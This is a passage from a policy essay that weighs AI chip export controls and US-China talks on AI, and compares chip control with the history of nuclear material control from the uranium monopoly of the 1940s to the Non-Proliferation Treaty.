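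Amodei's 2026 proposals face this conflict because they call for both cooperation with China and restrictions on it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's help in slowing AI while trying to widen the American lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which would keep chip restrictions out of any deal.

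Anthropic replies that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, and that a close race would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The claim about a close race is plausible but incomplete, since American companies also race one another. That is presumably why Amodei asks for coordination among democracies in his second step, which a lead over China can't provide.

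Whether the claim about talks holds depends on what the talks cover. Kumari describes several levels of agreement in Amodei's essay, from bans on particular dangerous uses of AI, through tests for acute risks and a global standards body, to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The narrowest agreements need little trust and don't require either side to give up its advantage. In September 2026 the US government announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while US controls on the most advanced chips were still in place. Amodei considers a broad limit on the pace of AI much harder to agree on because each side would have so much to gain by cheating. A refusal to discuss chips is likely to matter most in talks about that kind of limit.

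Shared fear of AI might give China a reason to cooperate without getting chips in return. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders have also warned about the dangers of AI. But their warnings are about foreign powers with advanced AI as well as the technology itself, and a larger American lead would increase their fear of those powers.

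China can also retaliate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. It could restrict rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the threat of such restrictions already makes the US government cautious about tightening its controls, and American data centres depend on Chinese components.

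A government could try the strategies in sequence, first building a lead and later offering to trade it. This keeps its options open, and some supporters want that. The AI Futures Project calls for strict chip controls but would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing and agreed on a framework for developing AI responsibly. Knowing when to switch is difficult. A government is most tempted to keep its lead when the lead is largest, which is also when it could get the most in exchange. Years of open rivalry may also leave China less willing to believe the offer. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

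### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Some opponents of strict controls argue that the United States would keep more leverage by selling chips. The Newsmax opinion column *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) says the Biden administration's restrictions led China to pour resources into domestic alternatives, which weakened American influence. On this argument, selling somewhat older chips would take customers and revenue from Huawei and keep Chinese developers reliant on American suppliers, so the United States could threaten to cut off their supply. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100. McGuire writes that concern about competition from Huawei was part of the reason.

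He replies that China would keep whatever it bought. A later threat to stop sales would therefore affect only future chips. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million is about seven times the 430,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run. If four Chinese companies divided the H200s equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

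Sales to China may also leave fewer chips for everyone else. The American think tank CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that the company's wafer supply is the bottleneck in expanding AI compute. If H200s compete with other AI chips for those wafers, each H200 sold to China adds to China's stock and reduces the supply for other buyers.

The dependence argument also assumes that China would build fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones. Anthropic doubts this, pointing out that China's main programmes for chip independence began years before the controls. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's efforts. This is reasonable evidence that China wants independence with or without the controls, but it doesn't rule out that the controls affected how much money and effort China commits.

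If the argument is right, selling chips to China would make US leverage last longer but shrink the US lead. That would suit a government that needs time to negotiate, provided it sold few enough chips that China kept needing more. It would be a bad policy for a government that expects decisive advances by 2028 or wants to slow down without losing first place.

China's response so far doesn't fully support either side. McGuire saw its earlier refusal to import the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But NDTV reported that by September 2026 Beijing was also avoiding the H200, to develop its own chip industry. By then, the offer of sales had added little to China's stock of chips and created little dependence.

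## The case that chip control cannot carry the weight

Proposals to ration chips and strategies to exploit a temporary lead both assume that refusing to sell chips gives those who control the supply a worthwhile advantage. Sceptics dispute this on three grounds. The erosion argument is that the chokepoint already matters less than governments think. The self-defeat argument is that using the chokepoint drives the rival to replace it. The third argument is that chips are unsuited to tight control because so many people use them for ordinary purposes. Most sceptics combine these arguments, but each depends on different facts.

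### Erosion

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, traces the idea of a chip chokepoint to the Cold War. Computing power then depended almost entirely on hardware, so a country without good semiconductors could not have good computing. Chatham House thinks the idea no longer fits AI. Demand is so high that resellers in third countries break the rules for profit, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. Developers can also improve models with better algorithms instead of better chips. And much of the value of AI now comes from how widely people use it, often through small models built for particular jobs.

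The main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Price comparisons in *Silent Saboteurs*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), indicate that the saving was mostly real. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of text) of output from its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which performed similarly. DeepSeek might have been selling at a loss, but Nebius, a cloud company outside China, offered R1 for $2.40. Even if three-quarters of OpenAI's price was profit margin, its cost would have been about six times what Nebius charged.

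DeepSeek's work is good evidence that a developer short of chips can build an efficient model, but weak evidence that chips have stopped mattering. Goujon and colleagues regard efficiency as a complement to compute, since developers with more chips can use the same techniques to build larger models. DeepSeek described its limited access to chips as a significant impediment. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, so the disagreement is about how much the limit matters.

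Recent events suggest that access to compute still matters quite a lot. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to supply Chinese clients with significant computing power. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, report that Tencent's president expected a future model to take longer to develop because the company would have less access to compute. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. If efficiency had made chips a minor input, these companies would hardly care. But both executives spoke within days of the announcement, so they were only predicting its effects.

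The erosion argument would look weak if Chinese models fell well behind over the next year or two while algorithms kept improving. It would look much stronger if the models stayed about seven months behind, the average gap Epoch AI found, although distillation could also keep the gap that small.

Chatham House wants to keep chip controls and add other layers: compute thresholds for training powerful models, limits on who can run which queries and at what scale, and identity checks on customers who reach frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it harder to get around all three than any one of them. This is sensible, but the layers are less independent than they look. Training thresholds and cloud checks still depend on somebody controlling large quantities of chips. Limits on queries don't reach open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, when users run them on their own hardware.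 Chatham House also thinks the layers need allies to coordinate, yet it advises those allies not to rely too heavily on an unpredictable United States.

### Self-defeat

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, takes roughly the view that chip controls work well today but will eventually make themselves ineffective. His paper proposes that private bodies certify AI developers, who would in return get some protection from lawsuits. He concedes that the Biden administration's controls worked reasonably well, but thinks they led China to redouble its investment in chips. In his view, further controls, including hardware-enabled mechanisms, would add to the incentive to build an alternative. He considers that alternative inevitable and thinks that once it exists, compute governance will no longer work as a tool of foreign policy.

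Ball doesn't say when China will become self-sufficient. Suppose it would take 15 years if China could buy American chips freely, and 10 years if it couldn't. Restriction would then deny China the chips for ten years, but the holders would lose five years of leverage they might have used later. Controls that speed up substitution are therefore self-defeating only if the acceleration is large or the later years matter more than the earlier ones. This makes Ball's argument a serious problem for a permanent scheme like the Secure Chips Agreement, but a much smaller one for someone who expects the decisive years to be 2027 and 2028.

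Chipmaking equipment poses a similar dilemma. In early 2025 the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their toolmakers service machines already installed in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would take over, China would need foreign toolmakers less, and the toolmakers would no longer know what the factories could do. But Goujon and colleagues point out that every month of foreign service also helps SMIC improve its process. Even announcing a control can encourage adaptation. News of American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory came out six months before they took effect, which gave Huawei ample time to stockpile it.

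Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the self-defeat argument, and his company has a lot of money at stake. When the US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. It also couldn't ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

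Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls boost local chipmakers* (2026). By May 2026 he put its share at practically zero and said the policy had "largely backfired" (BGR, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market Share In China*). Other figures suggest a less steep fall. BGR gives the earlier share as around 70%, and an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues puts Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025, three years after the controls began.

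Huang's case is about software as well as sales. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Patel, he says half of the world's AI developers are in China. He argues that if they write for Huawei's chips, the open models they publish will run best on those chips, and other countries that adopt the models will buy the chips too. Patel replies that developers can switch. Anthropic, for example, already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang answers that switching takes a lot of work, which most customers would rather avoid.

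Patel also makes a comparison that seems more useful to me. Tesla and Apple sold freely in China for years, and Chinese companies still came to dominate electric cars and smartphones there. China can evidently build substitutes without an American embargo to prompt it. Huang replies that computing platforms are harder to replace than cars. That is a reason the process might be slower for chips, but not a reason to think unrestricted sales would prevent it.

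Beijing's avoidance of the H200 supports the same conclusion. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong. Lifting American controls would do little to change this policy, though the controls may have helped to cause it. Mueller gives a plausible mechanism in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. Chinese companies were willing to buy American chips, while the Communist Party wanted self-sufficiency. By cutting the companies off, the United States gave them a reason to want self-sufficiency too.

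Nobody can observe how much China would have invested in chips without the controls. The best test would be to compare Chinese state support for chips with its support for technologies that the United States did not restrict. If support for those technologies grew as quickly after 2022, the argument that the controls are self-defeating would be much weaker. If support for chips grew much faster, that would be hard to explain without the controls.

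### The wrong kind of object

Even if chips stay scarce and China never replaces them, tight control could be a bad idea because chips are so useful for other things. Huang told Patel that the comparison with enriched uranium was "a lousy analogy", and that one could make the same case for controlling electricity.

Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and power stations, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, as electricity is. The same data centre might serve a hospital and somebody looking for flaws in a bank's software. To stop only the second customer, whoever controls the chips has to know something about what both are doing.

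There is no established way to detect dangerous computations while keeping all others private. Sastry and colleagues hope that future chips could report whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no, and reveal nothing else. Such a chip would remove much of the privacy objection if it worked and were secure, but they present it only as a possibility.

Until then, Ball thinks chips that monitor their own workloads would amount to a security vulnerability required by the government, and at worst a backdoor for surveillance. As a precedent, he cites the American law that required telephone companies to build in access for police wiretaps, which helped Chinese hackers get into American telecommunications networks. His objection applies much less to a simple export licence, which requires no change to the chip.

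Sastry and colleagues also list economic costs. The digital economy made up about 10% of US output by the estimate they cite, and much of its growth came from people being able to use computers without asking permission. Most of that activity needs no AI chips, so the figure is a very loose upper limit on the damage controls could do. Their more specific worry is that a threshold that covers only giant projects today will cover ordinary companies as everyone uses more compute. They suggest annual reviews to prevent this. At the rental price they use, $5.60 an hour for an H100, a training run at the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations would have cost about $520 million, so that threshold did not burden small firms.

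The scope of the controls has nevertheless tended to grow. The export rules covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, because it was too powerful. Ball notes that a policy of restricting a few products for China grew in about two years into the Biden administration's worldwide rule on chip access. Under that rule, a country like Switzerland could have imported only about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, with some exceptions. Mueller argues that this growth is unavoidable, because each new way around the controls brings another part of the digital economy under them. The Biden rule's repeal shows that controls can also shrink. Still, Sastry and colleagues accept that somebody might one day link many gaming cards to train a model, which would make it harder to exempt ordinary computers.

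They propose excluding consumer hardware and concentrating on industrial data centres, which avoids most of the burden on civilians. But they also admit that if governments follow this advice, more and more AI capabilities, including risky ones, will become possible on uncontrolled hardware. It is therefore hard for a government to limit both the burden on civilians and the gaps in control.

Concentration of power is a separate problem. Whoever decides who gets compute controls an increasingly important economic and political resource. Sastry and colleagues worry that companies could capture the regulator, that governments could suppress dissent, and that central planners could make poor economic decisions. Somebody might also seize the remote switches meant for enforcement. At the extreme, a worldwide system strict enough to stop every dangerous training run could help an authoritarian government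 stay in power permanently. Slowing AI this way therefore carries a risk beyond delaying its benefits, and that risk is larger when democratic institutions are already weakening.

I don't think anybody has a reliable estimate of whether this risk exceeds the one that the controls would reduce. It clearly applies more to a global moratorium or a government compute reserve than to a registry of chip sales. Private companies already hold a great deal of power over compute, so some concentration would exist even without the controls. The paper's safeguards include judicial review, whistleblower protection and legal limits on what regulators may demand. Evidence that such safeguards had restrained a powerful regulator through a change of government would weaken the objection considerably. The safeguards are least reassuring where a government has stopped obeying its courts, or where an international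 body has no court above it.

### Fixing one problem can worsen another

Answering one of these arguments does not answer the others. If Chinese chipmakers stalled for decades, better algorithms would still make the chokepoint less valuable, and tight control would still intrude on civilian users. If smuggling ended and algorithms stopped improving, China would have more reason than ever to make its own chips. A chip that protected privacy perfectly would not help with either Chinese chipmaking or better algorithms.

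The November 2026 rule shows how a fix for erosion can worsen the other problems. One analyst estimates that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, so the rule closes a large gap. But analysts expect it to turn Chinese-made chips from a back-up plan into a priority. It also gives American officials a say over whom data centres in other countries serve. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

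Sceptics also weaken their case when they combine these arguments carelessly. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, Huang says that China doesn't need American chips and that Huawei is flourishing without American competition. He may well be right about Huawei, but his claim that China doesn't need American chips is hard to reconcile with Kok and colleagues' report that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers like DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. If China really had enough chips, neither the controls nor further American sales would make much difference to it.

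### What a leaky control can still do

The defenders' general reply is that a control doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Patel argues to Huang that there is no single threshold of compute that matters. Each additional chip helps a developer train a better model or run more copies of one, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He says a short delay can also help, as with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic held it back from general release so that American companies could first use it to repair their systems.

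The same reasoning applies to rented compute. If overseas data centres supply 30% of the compute Chinese firms use, and licences and evasion preserve half of that under the new rule, the firms lose 15% of their compute. That would slow them down, even though there would be many examples of the rule failing.

Ball reports a related defence, that the controls are meant to keep China from using AI widely across its economy, even if they can't keep it from getting a frontier model. He finds this logical but not very comforting. If frontier AI is a weapon, an adversary may need only one good model and enough chips to run it.

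This reply therefore supports chip control much better as a source of delay, or as one part of an agreement, than as a replacement for agreement. These more modest uses also make it easier to limit the burden on civilians. A government that can tolerate some leakage can leave gaming cards alone and do without backdoors, while one that needs to stop every dangerous training run probably can't.

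## Whether control of nuclear material made up for weak political agreement

Governments have tried twice to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling nuclear material. In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to keep uranium away from the Soviet Union, without any Soviet agreement. From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep weapons material away from other countries. American chip policy towards China is more like the first effort, though people who compare chips to uranium usually have the second in mind.

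### Buying up the uranium

A country that wanted an atomic bomb needed uranium, either to enrich or to turn into plutonium in a reactor. The richest known source in the 1940s was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where some ore contained more than 60% uranium oxide, while mines elsewhere often worked ore with less than 1%. In June 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to gain control of uranium outside American and British territory, along with thorium, which reactors can also turn into bomb material. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, chaired the Trust. Within months Belgium gave the two countries first claim on the Congo's uranium for about ten years.

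By the end of 1945, Groves estimated that the Trust's members and suppliers controlled about 97% of the world's uranium production. He told American officials that the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it had little good ore. Many of the project's scientists expected it to take about five. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

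Groves had counted known deposits that could be mined at a reasonable cost, but Soviet leaders were willing to mine uranium at almost any cost. In 1945 a Soviet team searching occupied Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. The first Soviet reactor to make plutonium for weapons held roughly 150 tonnes of uranium, so this was a large share of what the programme needed to start. Yulii Khariton, the physicist who led the design of the bomb, later recalled the programme's scientific director telling him that the find had saved about a year. More ore came from Czechoslovakia, from poor deposits in Central Asia, and from Saxony in eastern Germany, where Western experts had not expected much. The Saxon mines became one of the largest uranium operations in the world. Much of the early mining relied on prisoners and conscripted workers.

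Control of ore also did nothing to stop the spread of information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

The Trust probably delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, since uranium was one of the programme's tightest constraints until about 1948. But the delay can't have been very long, because the Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme to its first test, and the United States had taken about three. The comparison is rough, since the Soviets had a stolen design but were working in a country in ruins. Even so, a year or two seems a generous estimate of the delay, and Groves was counting on a much longer one.

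O'Keefe's figure of more than 90% for the American and allied share of the chip supply chain could easily be misread in the same way as Groves's 97%. A market share shows who supplies a product at today's price and quality, but a government that thinks its survival depends on the product will accept a much worse version at a much higher price. Chips are harder to replace than uranium, though. Many countries have uranium in the ground, so a determined state mostly has to find and mine it, while an EUV machine takes years of engineering to reproduce. The uranium case is therefore better evidence that governments overestimate their chokepoints than that a chip monopoly would last only four years.

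### The plans of 1946

While the Trust was buying ore, some American officials were working out how to give up the monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing other powerful technologies. They think proposals that would normally seem naive were taken seriously because the bomb was so spectacular and international politics was already in crisis.

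The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired its board of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The consultants didn't believe inspection alone would work. If states could run their own enrichment plants and promised to make only fuel, inspectors would have to judge their intentions, which could change suddenly.

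The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States could still operate safer facilities, such as research reactors, under licence. The rule was unusually clear, because a state that mined or enriched uranium on its own would be breaking it, whatever it said the uranium was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil, and the others would have time to respond.

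The plan still needed the superpowers to cooperate. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, enforcement would have relied on transparency and shared security measures instead of immediate punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, states that broke the rules would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

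Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse. Foreign surveyors would have learned where its uranium was and seen much else in a closed country. Governments friendly to the United States would probably have dominated the Authority. The Soviet Union would also have had to stop its bomb programme at once, while the Americans kept their bombs for the time being and would still know how to build them afterwards. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports that Boudreaux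 and colleagues (2025) emphasise this inequality and conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe give more weight to the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, which suggests that he wanted a Soviet bomb whatever the terms. If Moscow instead objected mainly to the unequal terms, a fairer plan might have succeeded. The uranium monopoly may have made agreement harder, because an American official who believed Groves's estimate that a Soviet bomb could take up to 20 years had little reason to make concessions in 1946.

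Proposals for chip agreements can have the same problem with the order of steps. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, a state outside the group would have to accept the rules before it received more chips, while the members would already have theirs. China could reasonably object, as Gromyko did, that it would have to give up its freedom of action first and then depend on its rival's good faith.

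### How the rivals came to agree

The UN commission closed in 1952, and governments settled for a much more modest arrangement. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was meant to promote that technology and check that recipients didn't use it for weapons. At first it inspected only the plants and materials that states placed under its safeguards, often because a supplier required it.

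France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. By then the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other, and neither wanted more nuclear powers. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews that would include Germans, and the Soviet Union refused to sign a nonproliferation treaty that allowed it. The United States let the idea drop, and by the end of 1966 the two governments had agreed on the core of the treaty's text.

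The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue this treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping further spread. They think a broad agreement on AI is similarly unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

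The timing fits, but there is only one case, and vulnerability and the wish to keep others out arose at about the same time. The quarrel over West Germany suggests that the wish to keep others out was a major reason for agreement. That wish may be enough by itself for a narrow agreement, such as keeping AI chips from terrorists. Vulnerability probably matters more for agreements that restrain the powers themselves, because a state that still hopes to win has little reason to accept limits.

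Under the treaty, the superpowers kept their own bombs, mines and enrichment plants, and didn't use control of material to restrain each other. France and China stayed outside the treaty until 1992, so the system could start without every nuclear power's consent. Control of material reduced how much agreement the system needed, because inspectors could check other states' promises by counting their nuclear material, but it didn't replace the agreement between Washington and Moscow.

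### What control of material achieved afterwards

Safeguards and export controls still deserve a good deal of credit, because making enough fissile material has usually been the hardest part of building a bomb. Iraq, for example, belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors while running a secret enrichment programme at undeclared sites. The monitoring failed badly, and inspectors discovered the programme's scale only after the Gulf War of 1991. But after years of work and billions of dollars, Iraq still hadn't enriched enough uranium for one weapon. After the discovery, the IAEA sought broader powers, and in 1997 it approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it.

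South Korea had arranged to buy from France a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, but gave up the purchase in 1976 after the United States objected strongly. The plant gave the United States a specific target for pressure, because a bomb programme has no material without a reprocessing or enrichment plant. But South Korea gave way because it depended on American protection, and few rivals of the United States depend on it.

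North Korea's programme shows that inspectors can learn a lot from nuclear material and still fail to stop a country from getting a bomb. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Inspectors found from their samples that it had separated plutonium several times, so the declaration was false. Negotiations later froze the known plutonium facilities for some years, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

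It's hard to say how many more nuclear powers there would be without these controls, because many states never seriously wanted a bomb and others relied on a superpower to protect them. It seems likely that control of material delayed states determined to build a bomb and gave other states time to respond, and that the response depended on politics.

### Kilograms and chips

Nuclear inspectors have a stable measure of how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA calls it a significant quantity, the approximate amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20%, which needs more enrichment before it is useful in a bomb. The usual goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium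 within about a month, because a state that had the other parts of a bomb ready could use the material quickly.

The agency has used these figures since the 1970s. Some critics think they are too high, and the Nagasaki bomb needed only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Skilled designers can use less material than beginners, but too small a mass can't sustain a chain reaction.

For AI, the equivalent quantity would be the number of chips that could train a dangerous model in a given time. Rearranging the earlier formula for a training run gives n = C/(r × u × T), where T is the time allowed. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, n was about 430,000 H100s.

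The number of operations required, C, falls as algorithms improve, unlike the mass of a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for the same capability halves every year. After four years the run would take about 27,000 H100s, or fewer than 7,000 chips that were four times as fast. An inspector who still used the old figure would think that 27,000 missing chips were a sixteenth of what a developer needed, when they were already enough. Members of a chip agreement would therefore have to keep agreeing on lower thresholds, while nuclear diplomats have never had to negotiate the mass of a bomb every year.

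Chips age, as Belfield points out, while plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. But a hidden stock of chips can become more dangerous as it ages, because better algorithms can make old chips more useful for a fixed task even as some of them fail. If a state has 100,000 chips and loses a tenth of them each year, about 66,000 are left after four years. With the same yearly halving of C, those chips can do what more than a million could have done at the start.

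Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Plutonium often passes through plants as a liquid or a powder, and inspectors can measure it only to within some margin of error. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the total could be off by 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. Chips can be counted one by one and can carry serial numbers. Hatz reports Baker's (2023) argument that verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than past successful nuclear verification, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early enough.

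Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, though. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear facilities are recognisable and fairly separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors can learn a lot about them without seeing much else. Military and civilian AI are mixed together and often functionally the same, so an inspector who sees enough to tell them apart may also see military plans and commercial secrets. States then refuse inspections or accept only ones too weak to be useful.

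Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a cartel that required military AI to have distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or its own safety protocols. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. This would be useful for systems that a government is willing to acknowledge, but much less useful for a secret programme, because the state would leave off the watermarks and use ordinary commercial chips.

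### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have agreed on very little. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two countries' officials held their first dialogue on the subject in September, as part of trade talks. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Both promise an exchange of views, with the next in or by November.

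The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Nuclear history gives some reason for caution. According to Hatz, Ding (2024) studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that sharing complex safety technology took a great deal of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Sharing tests for dangerous AI capabilities may carry the same risk, since a good test can reveal how to draw the capability out.

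The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the 16 November rule on chip exports and overseas data centres, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was therefore trying both to cooperate with China and to deny it compute. China threatened countermeasures. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule, they pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

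Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin.

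The closest nuclear parallel is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what either side builds or give inspectors anything to check. The two countries took another five years to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by then neither was trying to deny the other the means to make nuclear weapons.

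Some of the fear that helped produce that treaty may now be developing over AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on an earlier summit, one contributor says Beijing worries that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. But he concludes that American developers must stay ahead, which falls well short of accepting that neither side can win.

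The United States and China may find it easier to agree on restricting others. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would leave the major powers vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. He thinks the greater danger is that AI would help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, the two countries share an interest like the one the United States and the Soviet Union had in the 1960s, and they could pursue it together by controlling chips.

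China would probably want to join such an arrangement as a supplier that helps write the rules, as the Soviet Union did. That is hard to reconcile with controls meant mainly to keep advanced chips from China, so the United States would probably have to give up some of those controls for China to join.

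## What chip control can reach: software, released models and military use

An agreement on AI chips can restrain only activities that need a lot of chips, whoever signs it. Many uses of AI do, but copying a finished model doesn't, and neither do some military uses. Controlling chips might help more with distrust between states, because rivals can check chips.

### Training, copying and running a model

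Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, about 430,000 H100s for 90 days in the earlier example. Running a model also takes chips, and the number depends on how much work the user wants from it. People who say that nobody can control AI software are usually thinking of copying it rather than training or running it.

Suppose one copy of a model needs eight H100s. A thief with 80 chips can run 10 copies, while a state with 800,000 chips can run 100,000, so the state gets ten thousand times as much work out of the same model. Chip control therefore limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, but mainly if the thief needs many copies.

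Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this limit tightens if developers improve results by letting models compute for longer on each task. If every task took a hundred times as much compute, the thief's 80 chips would complete a hundredth as many tasks. Stolen and open-weight models would then be worth less, because their users would still have to pay for the computing, which would be most of the cost.

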